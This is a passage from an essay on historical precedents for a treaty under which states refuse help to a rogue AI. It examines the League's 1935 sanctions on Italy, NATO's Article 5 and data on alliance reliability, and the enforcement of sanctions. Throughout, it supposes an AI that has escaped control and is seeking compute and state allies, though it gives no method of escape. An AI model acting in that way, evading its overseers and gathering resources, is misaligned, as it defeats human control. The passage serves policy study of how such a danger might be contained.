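The four bans took effect on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion. League experts counted how many governments had accepted and applied each ban by the end of January 1936, and Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs reprints their count.

| Proposal | Governments accepting | Governments reporting it in force |
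|---|---|---|
| I. Arms | 52 | 50 |
| II. Loans and credit | 52 | 48 |
| III. Imports from Italy | 50 | 44 |
| IV. Selected exports to Italy | 51 | 47 |

Enforcement had some gaps. Guatemala had accepted the proposals in principle but apparently enforced none of them, and Argentina's import ban was still before its parliament. The authorities in the international zone of Tangier applied no sanctions. Time's *The League Sanctions* reported that Poland endorsed all the sanctions but reserved the right to take delivery of warships that an Italian yard was building for it. Italy stopped publishing its trade statistics, so the experts had to reconstruct its trade from questionnaires sent to its trading partners. They expected this method to show the general trend but not exact figures.

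None of this explains why the sanctions failed. The import ban covered most of Italy's customers, and Italy's finances suffered. The Bank of Italy's gold holdings fell from 5.8 billion lire at the end of 1934 to 3.9 billion in October 1935 and 2.2 billion by August 1936, according to TWL Ethiopia. The decline began well before the sanctions, so they can explain only part of it. The queen led a campaign for Italian women to give their wedding rings to the state. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) estimates that the boycott would have needed roughly a year to use up Italy's foreign currency and force it to stop the war.

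A more basic fault of the export ban was that it covered goods that League members mostly controlled and left out those that Italy could easily buy elsewhere. Oil, coal, copper, cotton, pig iron and steel were all left off the list. Winston Churchill later pointed out that the League had banned exports of aluminium to Italy, though aluminium was almost the only metal of which Italy had a surplus. It had also banned scrap iron and iron ore, which Italian industry used little, but not steel billets. Spain's delegate had complained in Geneva at the time that there was no point in banning iron ore if Italy could have all the iron and steel it wanted.

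Baer (1973), in *Sanctions and Security*, is kinder to the governments involved, arguing that League members believed limited sanctions had a fair chance of success. They wanted to uphold the Covenant and push Italy towards a negotiated settlement, and expected economic pressure to achieve this over time. Many people expected the war to last more than a year, in which case a boycott that took a year to work might have been enough. Ethiopian resistance collapsed much sooner. Baer's account is a useful corrective to Churchill's, but the plan was still a considerable gamble because it depended on Ethiopia holding out for a year, and Ethiopia bore the risk.

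### The missing oil embargo

In early November Walter Riddell, the Canadian delegate, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the list. According to the minutes in the Canadian volume, the committee agreed almost unanimously but put off any action. The French delegate, Robert Coulondre, called it a decision in principle that would wait for the non-members whose help was necessary, and mentioned that one country in particular controlled a considerable part of the world's oil. The Soviet, Romanian and Dutch delegates agreed with him.

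Two delegates saw problems with this. Chile's García Oldini said that if members announced a ban on goods they did not control, non-members would sell more to Italy and keep the profits. He wanted to ask non-members before deciding. Belgium's Suetens expected Italy to use the warning to stock up, so that the embargo would achieve nothing when it came.

On 6 November the Committee of Eighteen adopted the idea as Proposal IVA. It would apply once "the conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised", and the committee set no date. A few weeks later the Canadian government announced that Riddell had expressed only a personal opinion. Meanwhile Italian buyers had noticed the danger. In Ristuccia's figures, an index of Italian oil prices rose from 85 in June to 120 in November, and the Italian state took control of oil imports in October.

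In December, less than a month after the sanctions began, the two leading sanctioning powers agreed to offer Italy much of what it was fighting for. The British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, planned to end the war by giving Italy large parts of Ethiopia and economic control of more. Ethiopia would have received a port in exchange. French newspapers published the terms, the British public was furious, and Hoare resigned.

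The League took up an oil embargo again in January 1936 and asked a committee of experts to study it. The experts met from 3 to 12 February and concluded that even a universal embargo would take about three to three and a half months to become fully effective. They found that an embargo by the participating states alone would work if the United States limited its own sales to their normal pre-1935 level. Otherwise, it would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy.

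The delay mattered because an oil embargo that started with the other sanctions on 18 November would have reached full effect between mid-February and early March, about two months before the war ended. If it had started on the day the experts finished, it would have reached full effect in mid-May at the earliest. Anthony Eden, Hoare's successor, proposed an oil embargo on 2 March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. Five days later Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had promised to keep demilitarised. Italian forces entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. The League decided on 4 July to end the sanctions, and members lifted them on 15 July, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*.

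All this time Italian troop ships and supplies had passed through the Suez Canal, the short route from Italy to East Africa. Britain had forces in Egypt and a powerful fleet nearby. According to a history that Ristuccia cites, the Admiralty believed that closing the canal would be enough by itself to force Italy to give in. Hoare and Laval ruled out closing it because of the risk of war. There was also a legal objection, because an 1888 convention required the canal to stay open in wartime.

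### Would coal and oil have stopped Italy?

The idea that an oil embargo would have saved Ethiopia owes a lot to Mussolini, who reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that it would have forced him to withdraw "within a week". Ristuccia tests the idea in a working paper using Italian statistics. He imagines embargoes on coal and crude oil that start on 18 November 1935 and last until the real sanctions ended. All League members take part, as do non-members other than Germany and the United States.

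For coal, he assumes that Germany would have sold Italy only as much as it actually did. Italy would have needed about 11.0 million tonnes from November to June. The state railways had 2.9 million tonnes in stock, and Italy would have mined about 1.0 million and bought 4.7 million from Germany. This total of 8.6 million tonnes would have left a shortfall of 2.4 million, or 22% of demand.

But industry and transport needed only 6.4 million tonnes, and most of the rest went to heating. Ristuccia thinks that the regime could have cut the rest by about a third at most, which would have reduced the gap to 0.9 million tonnes. Lower output in textiles, construction and building materials would have saved some more, and Germany could have supplied the remainder at a bearable cost in gold. Even without an embargo, Italy's coal imports fell from 13.5 million tonnes in 1935 to 8.7 million in 1936, while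 industrial production as a whole held steady. A coal embargo would have lowered living standards but probably would not have affected the war.

For crude oil, he fits a statistical model to monthly data from 1930 to 1935 to estimate how Italy's imports per unit of industrial output varied with the price of oil relative to wages, the price of other imports and the stock of industrial equipment. He then predicts how much crude Italy would have needed from March to June 1936, when its oil stocks would have run down, and compares this with what the United States might have supplied.

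The effect of a League embargo on crude oil would have depended almost entirely on what the Americans counted as normal sales. In their highest peacetime month, August 1934, they shipped about 11,400 tonnes of crude to Italy. Sales at that level every month would have met 72% of the predicted demand, and industrial production would have fallen by 28%. But if the Italian government had doubled the price of oil relative to labour, demand would have fallen enough to keep production roughly where it was. If the Americans had kept to their average of around 2,000 tonnes a month, production would have fallen by about 80%. Ristuccia concluded that the embargo would have failed without firm American help.

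These figures are less reliable than they look. The model predicts that Italy would have wanted no crude in June 1936, which is hard to believe and lowers the four-month average. Crude was also a small part of the oil that Italy used. Italy imported about 220,000 tonnes of it in 1935, whereas its transport sector alone burned 2.4 million tonnes of fuel oil and similar products in 1937.

The published article, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (Ristuccia 2000), also covers fuel oil and the heavy residues that Italian plants turned into lighter products, and this reverses the result. It finds that an embargo by the League alone could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels. The working paper's trade figures suggest why. In the year to June 1935, American suppliers provided between 3% and 19% of Italy's fuel oil imports in any month,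 and less than 10% of its residual oil. If they had sold only their usual amounts, Italy would have had to find nearly all of its fuel oil elsewhere.

Even a successful embargo would probably not have worked the way Mussolini described. The League's experts estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 tonnes of oil in stock in December 1935 and was using 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month in the war zone. If Italy had given the army priority, those stocks could have supplied it for nearly two years. The pressure would have come from shortages in factories and transport at home, and Mussolini would have had to decide how much of that he could tolerate. His remark to Hitler was a boast about a danger he had escaped, and it is weak evidence about fuel supplies.

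### Washington and Geneva wait for each other

The United States was not a member of the League and declined to join the sanctions. The State Department later filed its correspondence from the autumn of 1935 under the heading *Refusal of the United States to associate itself with League of Nations sanctions against Italy*. American officials did show some interest, though. By the end of October the United States was the only non-member to have answered the Co-ordination Committee's letter about sanctions, as Papers Past's *Nations and Sanctions* records.

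Neutrality legislation did not allow President Roosevelt to impose an oil embargo, according to Strang, and American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. Someone would therefore have had to get Washington to agree to the peacetime limit in Ristuccia's second result. He believed Britain and France could have persuaded Washington to help if they had wanted to, but he called this a personal opinion.

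In *The Minister in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*, dated 27 January, the American minister Hugh Wilson (1936) doubted that League members would ban oil sales to Italy unless they felt that American supplies would not replace theirs. Their decision therefore depended largely on what Congress did about the neutrality law. Wilson also thought that if the United States cut its shipments first, League members would feel morally bound to follow, but he hoped they would not make their action look dependent on America's. At the end of February, Congress extended the existing law without adding oil.

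This was close to an assurance problem, but the commitments were uneven because the League governments had made a promise under Article 16 and the United States had not.

### Why governments stopped short

Historians mostly agree on why the sanctions were weak but disagree about how much each reason mattered. The absence of the United States and Germany from the League is the easiest reason to document, since delegates constantly mentioned non-members in the debate over oil sanctions. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the British and French governments also ruled out closing the Suez Canal, which would not have required the United States to hold back any oil.

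Fear of war explains both decisions. Strang writes that no nation would risk war with Italy to defend Ethiopia, and that an oil embargo might have provoked an Italian attack on League members. Mussolini encouraged this fear by warning Laval that he would treat such an embargo as an unfriendly act. Louis John Smith writes that Britain led the League into sanctions but refused any step likely to bring British and Italian forces into conflict in the Mediterranean.

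The timing counts somewhat against this explanation. Wilson reported in January that promises of help from other Mediterranean countries and Britain's own military preparations had eased British fears. The cabinets still blocked oil sanctions in March, when they should have been less afraid of Italy than in the autumn.

By then they were more afraid of Germany. Britain, France and Italy had formed a common front against Hitler at Stresa in April 1935, and the French government in particular wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Italy. Ristuccia argues that Britain and France had to choose between the League and Italy's friendship as a means of containing Germany, and that they lost both by trying to keep both. But the German threat could also be an argument for stronger sanctions. According to Wilson, most delegates in Geneva saw the oil embargo as a test of strength with Mussolini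 and a precedent they might need against Germany.

In his master's thesis, *An Infinite Scorn*, Farrell (2025) accepts that this contradiction was central to the failure but thinks that strategy alone cannot explain it. He also points to domestic politics, the interests of government departments and the temptation to leave the burden to others. British politics helps explain why there were sanctions at all. Strang finds that the cabinet expected a crushing defeat in the autumn 1935 election if it failed to support the League. Its senior members wanted above all to avoid war with Italy. Limited sanctions suited both aims, at least until the election.

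Applying the sanctions gradually made them less effective. Governments in the 1930s believed that mild sanctions would give an aggressor time to reconsider and spare their own traders unnecessary losses. Ristuccia notes that later theorists recommend the opposite, with the heaviest measures first and as little warning as possible, because a target uses the time to find new suppliers and build up stocks. The delay was partly due to this mistaken doctrine, but it also suited governments that had not decided whether they wanted the sanctions to succeed.

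Most plausibly, the outsiders were both a real obstacle to an oil embargo and a welcome excuse for not imposing one. Britain and France had one measure that did not depend on outsiders and another that might have needed only a limited American promise. They rejected the first and never pressed hard for the second because they were too reluctant to break with Italy.

### What carries over to a no-aid pact

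Fifty states could sign a no-aid pact and honestly try to comply, yet still withhold the wrong things. The League's negotiators began with the goods that their members controlled, but the drafters of a pact against helping a rogue AI would have to begin with what the AI needs, above all compute. If the signatories control most of the supply, what they can withhold will be much the same as what the AI needs. If an important supplier stays out, they will be tempted to ban loans and small services and leave large data centres for a later protocol.

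Ristuccia's second result gives a little hope about outsiders, because an oil embargo could have worked without the United States joining the League or adopting its whole programme. Similarly, a state that refused to sign a no-aid pact might still agree not to rent more computing power to unfamiliar customers than it did before the AI escaped. The comparison is imperfect, because any computing power that reached the AI could be dangerous, whereas Italy could have received some oil and still been in serious trouble.

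The League's timetable would be far too slow for a rogue AI. Members needed 46 days to put their first sanctions into force, and an oil embargo would have taken about three more months to hurt Italy. By then, if Shulman is right, a rogue AI's allies might already be too dangerous to attack. Members would also have less reason to apply pressure in stages, since there would be so little to negotiate. They would need to pass their laws and agree on the list of sanctions before any AI escaped. The League's Assembly recommended passing such laws in advance in 1921, but governments were still drafting both the laws and the list after Italy invaded in 1935.

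Letting each member judge whether a breach had occurred worked fairly well when the breach was an invasion. It would be much riskier in a pact where the evidence of a breach was disputed computer logs, because a government that wanted to keep trading could say, sincerely or not, that it was not convinced.

Some League members wanted to keep Italy as a partner against Germany, and members of a pact against rogue AI could face a similar conflict. The state sheltering the AI may be their ally, and they may fear a rival power more than the AI. This would be less likely if they regarded the rogue AI as the greatest danger they faced. Few governments thought that about Italy in 1935, when they were asked to risk a war for a distant country whose defeat did not directly threaten them. A rogue AI with its own data centres, by contrast, might threaten every member of the pact.

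The League could also tolerate a few absentees. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to take part in the sanctions, but their refusal did not decide the outcome, and a broad oil embargo might have worked without them. If a no-aid pact faced a weakest-link problem, a single absentee could make it fail.

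## NATO's Article 5 and how often allies keep their word

Article 16 of the League's Covenant was strictly worded, but League members loosened it before they ever used it. The twelve governments that founded NATO in 1949 chose looser wording from the start, yet allies and enemies took their promise seriously for most of the next seventy years, largely because of what the allies built to support it. But NATO is only one alliance, and it has faced few tests. Political scientists have gone through two centuries of wars to count how often governments kept burdensome promises to one another.

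### What Article 5 requires

When an armed attack on one ally triggers Article 5, the treaty requires each of the others to help it "forthwith" by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each ally must therefore act soon, but it decides for itself how. One government might send an armoured division and another field hospitals, and both could say that they had kept the promise.

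According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the United States deliberately worded Article 5 vaguely so that no aggressive European action could drag it into a war. It also wanted to avoid having to defend Europe's colonies, which is one reason the promise covers only a limited area. Article 5 did not apply when Argentina invaded the British Falkland Islands in 1982, because the treaty covers Atlantic islands only north of the Tropic of Cancer.

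Allies also have some freedom in deciding whether an attack has happened. NATO gives one state's invasion of another as the obvious example of an armed attack, but it assesses each case separately and accepts that the attacker may not be a state. The allies make joint decisions by consensus, so one reluctant government can hold up a joint finding, though it cannot stop the others from helping the victim on their own.

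Many other American alliances require even less. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, notes that almost all of America's two-party defence treaties require each side only to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution. They set no deadline and no minimum amount of help. President Eisenhower, who signed more than a third of America's post-war defence alliances, was particularly careful to avoid commitments that would limit his freedom to act.

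### The one time allies invoked it

NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. According to NATO (2006), the alliance's founders had instead imagined the United States coming to the rescue of a weak Europe after a Soviet invasion.

On 12 September the allies agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attack proved to have come from abroad. They confirmed on 2 October that it had. The encyclopedia article *2001 NATO Article 5 contingency* records that NATO took this step without an American request, and that Germany, Belgium, Norway and the Netherlands hesitated.

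The United States then asked for specific help, and on 4 October NATO announced eight measures in its *Statement to the Press* (2001). Allies agreed to share more intelligence and to open their airspace, ports and airfields to American forces. The alliance also said it was ready to send ships to the eastern Mediterranean and early-warning aircraft to support operations against terrorism.

According to NATO, seven of its radar planes helped patrol the skies over the United States from mid-October 2001 to mid-May 2002, with 830 crew members from 13 countries flying more than 360 sorties. The naval patrols began on 26 October. The United States, which doubted what NATO's forces could do, asked for no further help under Article 5. Many allies later fought in Afghanistan, but the NATO-led force there operated under a United Nations mandate.

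In 2001 the allies applied Article 5, which was written with a Soviet attack in mind, to an attack by a terrorist group. This suggests that a loosely worded trigger can be an advantage. But the allies took on little burden or danger under Article 5 itself, so their response is weak evidence of what they would do if keeping the promise meant fighting Russia.

### Why a loosely worded promise was believable

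During the Cold War, the United States stationed up to 193,000 soldiers in Europe, and it still had about 60,000 army troops there at the end of the century. A Soviet invasion would have killed Americans on the first day, so the president would have had to decide whether to abandon soldiers who were already fighting, rather than whether to send them.

Suppose a government would lose 50 units of value by joining a war and 40 by staying out, where the 40 comes from damaged interests and lost reputation. It stays out. If the attack also threatens several thousand of its own soldiers, and abandoning them would add 25 to its losses, it would lose 65 by staying out, so it joins, even though the treaty is the same. Soldiers can have this effect even if they could not win. The Western garrisons in West Berlin were far too small to hold the city, but an attack on them would have been an attack on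 the United States, Britain and France.

Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist at Rice University, explains in an article for Good Authority that shared bases and peacetime coordination also make it easier for allies to fight together and give them more reason to keep their promises. An American general commands NATO's forces in Europe, and allied staffs plan in peacetime what each country's units would do. A government that dropped out would leave a gap in the plan that its allies would notice at once.

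Bases and exercises also cost money, and a government that secretly intended to abandon its allies would have less reason to pay for them, so the spending is a useful signal of its intentions. Money already spent does not make it more painful to stay out of a war later, but having troops in the path of an attack does. Leeds adds that a country stakes its reputation on a public legal commitment, which matters for the allies that host no foreign troops.

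The drawback of relying on troops is that a government can bring them home in a few months without breaking any treaty, which weakens its promise even though the wording stays the same.

### Counting kept and broken promises

The first statistical studies of alliances, published in 1980, found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that many of the states that stayed out had never promised to join. Some treaties applied only to a named enemy or region, and many did not require any fighting.

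They therefore looked up the alliances that each country in a list of wars had at the time, and read the treaties to see whether the war met their conditions. They counted a promise as honoured if the ally fought on its partner's side or stayed neutral, as promised, and as broken if it fought against its partner or failed to provide promised help. Each combination of a war and an alliance was a separate case, so one war could produce several. Allies kept their promises in 74.5% of cases between 1816 and the end of the Second World War.

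In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds used similar data for 1816 to 1944 and again found that allies honoured about 75% of their commitments.

*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, used the same approach as Leeds and her colleagues but extended the period to 2003 and found a much lower rate. According to Storm, the paper found that allies honoured 50% of all commitments and only 41% of promises to defend a partner. For defence promises after 1945, the figure was 14%, which matches six honoured cases out of 43.

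Most recently, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances whose obligations a war triggered, which falls between the earlier estimates. They used updated data covering two hundred years and tried several coding rules.

| Study | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to 1945 | 74.5% |
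| *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* | 1816 to 1944 | about 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all commitments | 1816 to 2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence promises | 1816 to 2003 | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence promises | after 1945 | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | about two thirds |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 74.5% and 41% comes from the different periods covered. Storm counts 59 tests of defence alliances before 1945 and 43 afterwards in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data. If allies kept their word in 41% of all 102 tests but in only six of the later ones, they must have kept it in roughly 60% of the earlier ones. That is still below the 74.5% that Leeds and her colleagues found, but they also counted promises not to attack a partner, which are usually easier to keep than promises to fight for one.

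Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, especially those with many members, but they trace the low figure for those larger alliances to a few closely related cases. There is similar repetition in Storm's list of Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's cases, which counts the Arab League's defence pact as a broken promise seven times, from the Suez crisis of 1956 to the Iraq war of 2003. But this repetition does not explain the low share of promises honoured, which would rise only from 14% to 17% (six out of 36) without those seven cases.

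Large alliances also have more chances to fail a test that requires every ally to take part. If ten allies each have a 90% chance of taking part, the chance that all ten do is only 35%, so large alliances will look unreliable under this test even when most of their members keep their word. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded the alliance between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because their data did not count New Zealand as a participant. A later version of the data does count it, so under their rules the alliance would count as honored. Chiba and colleagues estimate reliability separately for alliances and for individual allies.

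Another problem is deciding how much help counts. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann treated a state as taking part in a war if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. The 830-person mission that NATO sent to patrol American skies in 2001 would not have qualified by itself. It is not in their data anyway, because they counted only wars between states.

Storm's main example is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. Communist China fired almost 475,000 shells at islands held by Taiwan, killing 489 of its soldiers. The United States supplied Taiwan with artillery and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply boats, and announced that American forces were ready to use nuclear weapons. China stopped the shelling in October on condition that the escorts ended, and later resumed it on a smaller scale. Taiwan kept the islands. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann still recorded this as a broken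 promise, because the United States had not joined the war.

Under the same rules, the United States counts as having kept none of its promises in five tests between 1945 and 2003. Two of the five come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could hardly have kept its word by fighting for either side. Storm reasonably concludes that researchers should study individual cases more closely and recognise degrees of help. But a looser standard is also risky, because almost any government can point to some small contribution.

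### The alliances that nobody attacks

All these studies can test an alliance only when there is a war. If aggressors avoid countries whose allies look dependable, the most dependable alliances will rarely enter the data. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases researchers can observe differ from the ones they cannot.

In a hypothetical group of 100 alliances, 80 are firm and would keep their promise 95% of the time, while the other 20 are shaky and would keep it 30% of the time. Aggressors can roughly tell them apart, so they attack 5% of the firm alliances and 50% of the shaky ones.

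| | Firm | Shaky | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that allies keep the promise | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Wars | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Expected promises kept | 3.8 | 3 | 6.8 |

A researcher studying the 14 wars would find that allies kept their promises 49% of the time, although the average across all 100 alliances is 82%. The record also leaves out the wars that alliances prevented. If aggressors would have attacked half of the countries had there been no alliances, there would have been 50 wars instead of 14, and the firm alliances prevented the other 36.

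Real data fit this story fairly well. According to Storm, war tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those active from 1945 to 2003. NATO is among the untested ones. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann themselves suggest that nuclear weapons may have kept the strongest powers' alliances out of their sample, leaving it full of weaker states. Leeds finds that defence pacts make attacks on their members less likely.

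Selection can also work in the other direction. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, Johnson and Wolford (2022) use a game-theoretic model to show that signs of an unreliable alliance provoke disputes but also encourage its members to make concessions instead of risking war. Some shaky alliances would then drop out of the data before war tested their promises. If half of the ten shaky cases in the example ended in concessions, there would be nine wars, and allies would keep their promises in 59% of them, which is closer to the true average but still well below it.

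The effect is a good reason to think that 14% understates how reliable a typical promise was after 1945. Nobody knows how large the effect is or what the right figure would be, because nobody can observe what the allies of countries that were not attacked would have done.

### Whether democracies are more reliable

Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliance promises, and argued that this was because their leaders suffer more for doing so. She also found that major powers were more likely to break theirs, which she argued was because they suffer less for it. States were also more likely to break a promise if their power or way of making policy had changed since they signed.

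Other researchers dispute that democracies are more reliable allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch argued that they may be less so in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attribute reliability to a state's geopolitical situation and its opportunities to back out rather than to its domestic institutions. They point out that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Biden's pledge to defend "every inch" of NATO territory did not reassure the allies closest to Russia. Poland raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons, and Latvia brought back conscription.

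The Polish and Latvian decisions are weak evidence on their own, since a country may want a larger army even if it trusts its allies completely. But the selection effect makes the whole comparison difficult. Storm cites research by Kuo, who argues that alliances that avoid war tend to have more democratic members and more trade between them. If so, the most typical democratic alliances are missing from the data.

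Nieman and Gibler's answer would be the more encouraging one for a no-aid pact, because the pact's drafters could do something to limit opportunities to back out. They could not change how member states are governed, and the pact would need China and probably other non-democracies.

### NATO's credibility in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term has tested how much of NATO's credibility depends on the United States. Bergmann (2026), in a policy brief for the Dutch institute Clingendael, writes that allies no longer see American security guarantees as ironclad. He says the administration doubts whether alliances are assets and uses them to get economic and political concessions.

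The most unusual dispute was over Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a NATO member. Trump wanted the United States to acquire it, and early in 2026 the White House said that using the military was "always an option" (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, 2026). NATO's founders built the alliance to deal with attacks from outside. It has no procedure for expelling a member, and because it works by consensus, a member that attacked another could block a joint response. In the alliance studies, an attack on an ally counts as a broken promise, as when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, its Warsaw Pact partner, in 1956.

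In May, Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced that 5,000 American troops would leave Germany. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Pentagon carried this out by cancelling a rotation of 4,000 troops to Poland that had already begun. It describes the decision as a knee-jerk reaction to disparaging comments by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, made without the usual consultation with European allies. Although the number of soldiers was small compared with the Cold War garrison, allies and enemies have less reason to treat the troops' presence as a commitment if a president will move them because of an insult.

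American long-range missiles raised a similar problem. In 2024 the Biden administration agreed to station some in Germany until Europe could develop its own, which Europe is now unlikely to do before the 2030s. The German Marshall Fund's *Withdrawing Credibility* describes the resulting gap in weapons as serious, but says the greater concern is how Washington's later decision on the missiles affected trust in its commitment. Russia has to believe that the United States would use the forces that remain.

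According to RUSI's *NATO 3.0*, American officials have said that the nuclear guarantee still covers Europe and have signalled that more allies could host aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs. They believe that this can make up for having fewer conventional forces. It may do so against an all-out attack, but it is less convincing against a small one, because a president with few troops in the area would have to choose between doing little and threatening nuclear war.

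The best evidence on how perceptions have changed comes from *Retrenchment Signaling and the Erosion of NATO Credibility under Trump 2.0* (Smetana, Sukin, Vranka and colleagues, 2026). The study repeatedly surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Canada and Russia over a year, as well as members of the British and German parliaments. It found that the credibility of American commitments to NATO fell sharply during the first year of Trump's second term. The credibility of the other allies rose, but by less, so NATO as a whole lost credibility. An earlier summary, *Retrenchment Signaling in Military Alliances* (2026), reports that British politicians trusted American commitments even less than the public did.

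Surveys show what people expect, but governments might behave differently in a real attack. Expectations still matter, because an alliance deters an enemy only if the enemy expects the allies to fight. The Russian public's opinion is useful here, but the Russian leadership's opinion matters most, and no survey can measure it directly.

The allies' dispute over the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 falls outside Article 5, because the strait, between Iran and Oman, is far from the area the article covers. An ally that declines an American request for help there may annoy Washington, but it does not break the treaty. Storm gives a similar example from Asia. When India and Pakistan fought in 1971, the United States had no duty to defend Pakistan under their shared regional alliance, because it had limited its promise to communist aggression. (A separate agreement with Pakistan did create such a duty.)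 The legal distinction is clear, but a president who thinks that allies have let him down outside the treaty may be less willing to help them under it.

Despite this, NATO may still last. Most American alliances have, and Leeds lists several reasons a strong country would want to keep them, including military bases, protection for its trade, and influence over its allies' negotiations with rivals. But an alliance can survive for years after people have stopped fully believing in its promise, and deterrence depends more on that belief than on the alliance's survival.

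### Refusing an AI compared with joining a war

If governments refused to help a rogue AI only as reliably as they have joined their allies in war, a no-aid pact would almost certainly fail. If ten states could each supply what the AI needs, and each had a 75% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would refuse is under 6%. If each had a two-thirds chance of refusing, it is under 2%. NATO does not depend on every member in this way, because a few strong allies could defend a small one even if many of the others did not fight.

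Refusing to help an AI should be easier than going to war, though. An ally that joins a war risks its own people's lives, whereas a state that refuses an AI mainly gives up what the AI has offered. A state can also keep a promise not to help by doing nothing, which would break a promise to fight. The historical figures partly support this. If Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that allies kept 50% of all commitments but 41% of defence promises, allies must have kept more than half of the others, such as promises to stay neutral. That is still far from the 95% used earlier as an example, and few of those states had received an offer as tempting as the one Shulman describes.

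Secrecy makes states' refusal to help a rogue AI less reliable than the comparison with alliances suggests. Everyone can see when an ally fails to join a war, and its reputation suffers immediately. A government that secretly gives an AI server space may expect to protect its reputation and keep the technology it receives in return.

The selection effect is less comforting here, because a rogue AI would go to the shakiest governments first. In the example with 100 alliances, the pact's designers should worry more about the 30% than they are reassured by the 82%. Leeds's findings about who defaults are also discouraging, because major powers have the most compute, and technology from an AI could change a state's power soon after that state signed.

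The members' other promise, to act against states that help an AI, is much closer to Article 5. It could probably use similar wording, because a few powerful members might be enough to enforce it, and they will want to choose their own methods. The promise not to help needs to be much stricter. If every member could decide for itself which refusals were "necessary", one member that interpreted the promise loosely might be enough to supply the AI.

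The allies' procedure after the September 11 attacks would be worth copying. They agreed within a day on what they would do if the attacks had come from abroad, then took three weeks to establish where the attacks had come from. Members of a no-aid pact could likewise suspend a suspicious customer's access to compute at once and determine later whether the customer was a front for an AI.

States in a pact against a rogue AI could not so easily copy NATO's garrisons. American soldiers in Germany made it hard for the United States to stay out of a war there, whatever the president of the day thought of the treaty. A bare promise to refuse an AI would not be made harder to break in the same way. Resident inspectors at large data centres might be a partial substitute, since a government would have to deceive or expel them before it could help the AI. But as the cancelled deployment to Poland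 shows, people stationed abroad make a promise believable only while their own government is willing to leave them there.

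## How sanctions pledges are kept and evaded

There is far more evidence about sanctions than about alliances, because traders test sanctions every day at ports and banks, whereas allies may never face a war that tests their promises. Sanctions are also closer to the main obligation that members of a no-aid pact would have.

### From a decision to the border

The UN Security Council can order sanctions by a binding resolution, which needs nine votes from its fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The UN Charter then requires every UN member to carry out the decision, including those that had no vote. The veto rules out UN sanctions on the permanent members, and usually on their close allies. If the Council is blocked, a group of governments can agree on sanctions among themselves, but their agreement binds nobody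 else.

A resolution doesn't bind a trading company until the company's government writes the ban into national law. The European Union can do this for all its members with one regulation, and an American president can usually do it with an executive order. Some other governments take many months, and a few never do it.

Banks and customs officers then have to apply the law. Banks compare their customers with constantly changing lists of sanctioned people, companies and ships. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) reproduces a typical notice, in which UN staff told governments on 16 November about a change made to the North Korea list three days earlier. A smuggler can set up a new company faster than the old one can be listed. Customs officers mostly see paperwork and open only a small share of containers. An exporter can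 misdescribe the goods, or truthfully declare that they are going to a permitted country where the buyer plans to resell them to a sanctioned buyer.

To monitor sanctions, the Council usually sets up a committee of all its members, which works by consensus, so any member can delay a decision. A panel of experts investigates. Its mandate normally runs for about a year, and any permanent member can veto each renewal.

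Penalties fall mainly on companies. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and paid almost $9 billion for handling transactions linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. No court can punish a government this way for breaking sanctions as a matter of policy. The UN Security Council could impose sanctions on that government too, but only by passing another resolution. Enforcement is therefore toughest on businesses in countries that want to comply.

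### Whether states comply and whether the target gives way

Most debate over whether sanctions "work" concerns whether the target changes its behaviour. The economist Gary Hufbauer gives the best-known figures in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an exchange of essays with three other scholars. He and his co-authors studied 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014 and counted about a third as successes. They used a generous standard, counting an episode as a success if the governments imposing sanctions achieved part of what they wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially to it.

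Hufbauer splits the episodes into two periods. Added together, they give the following results.

| Aim of the sanctions | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 23 | 23 | 50% |
| Regime change and democratisation | 29 | 61 | 32% |
| Disrupting military adventures | 4 | 16 | 20% |
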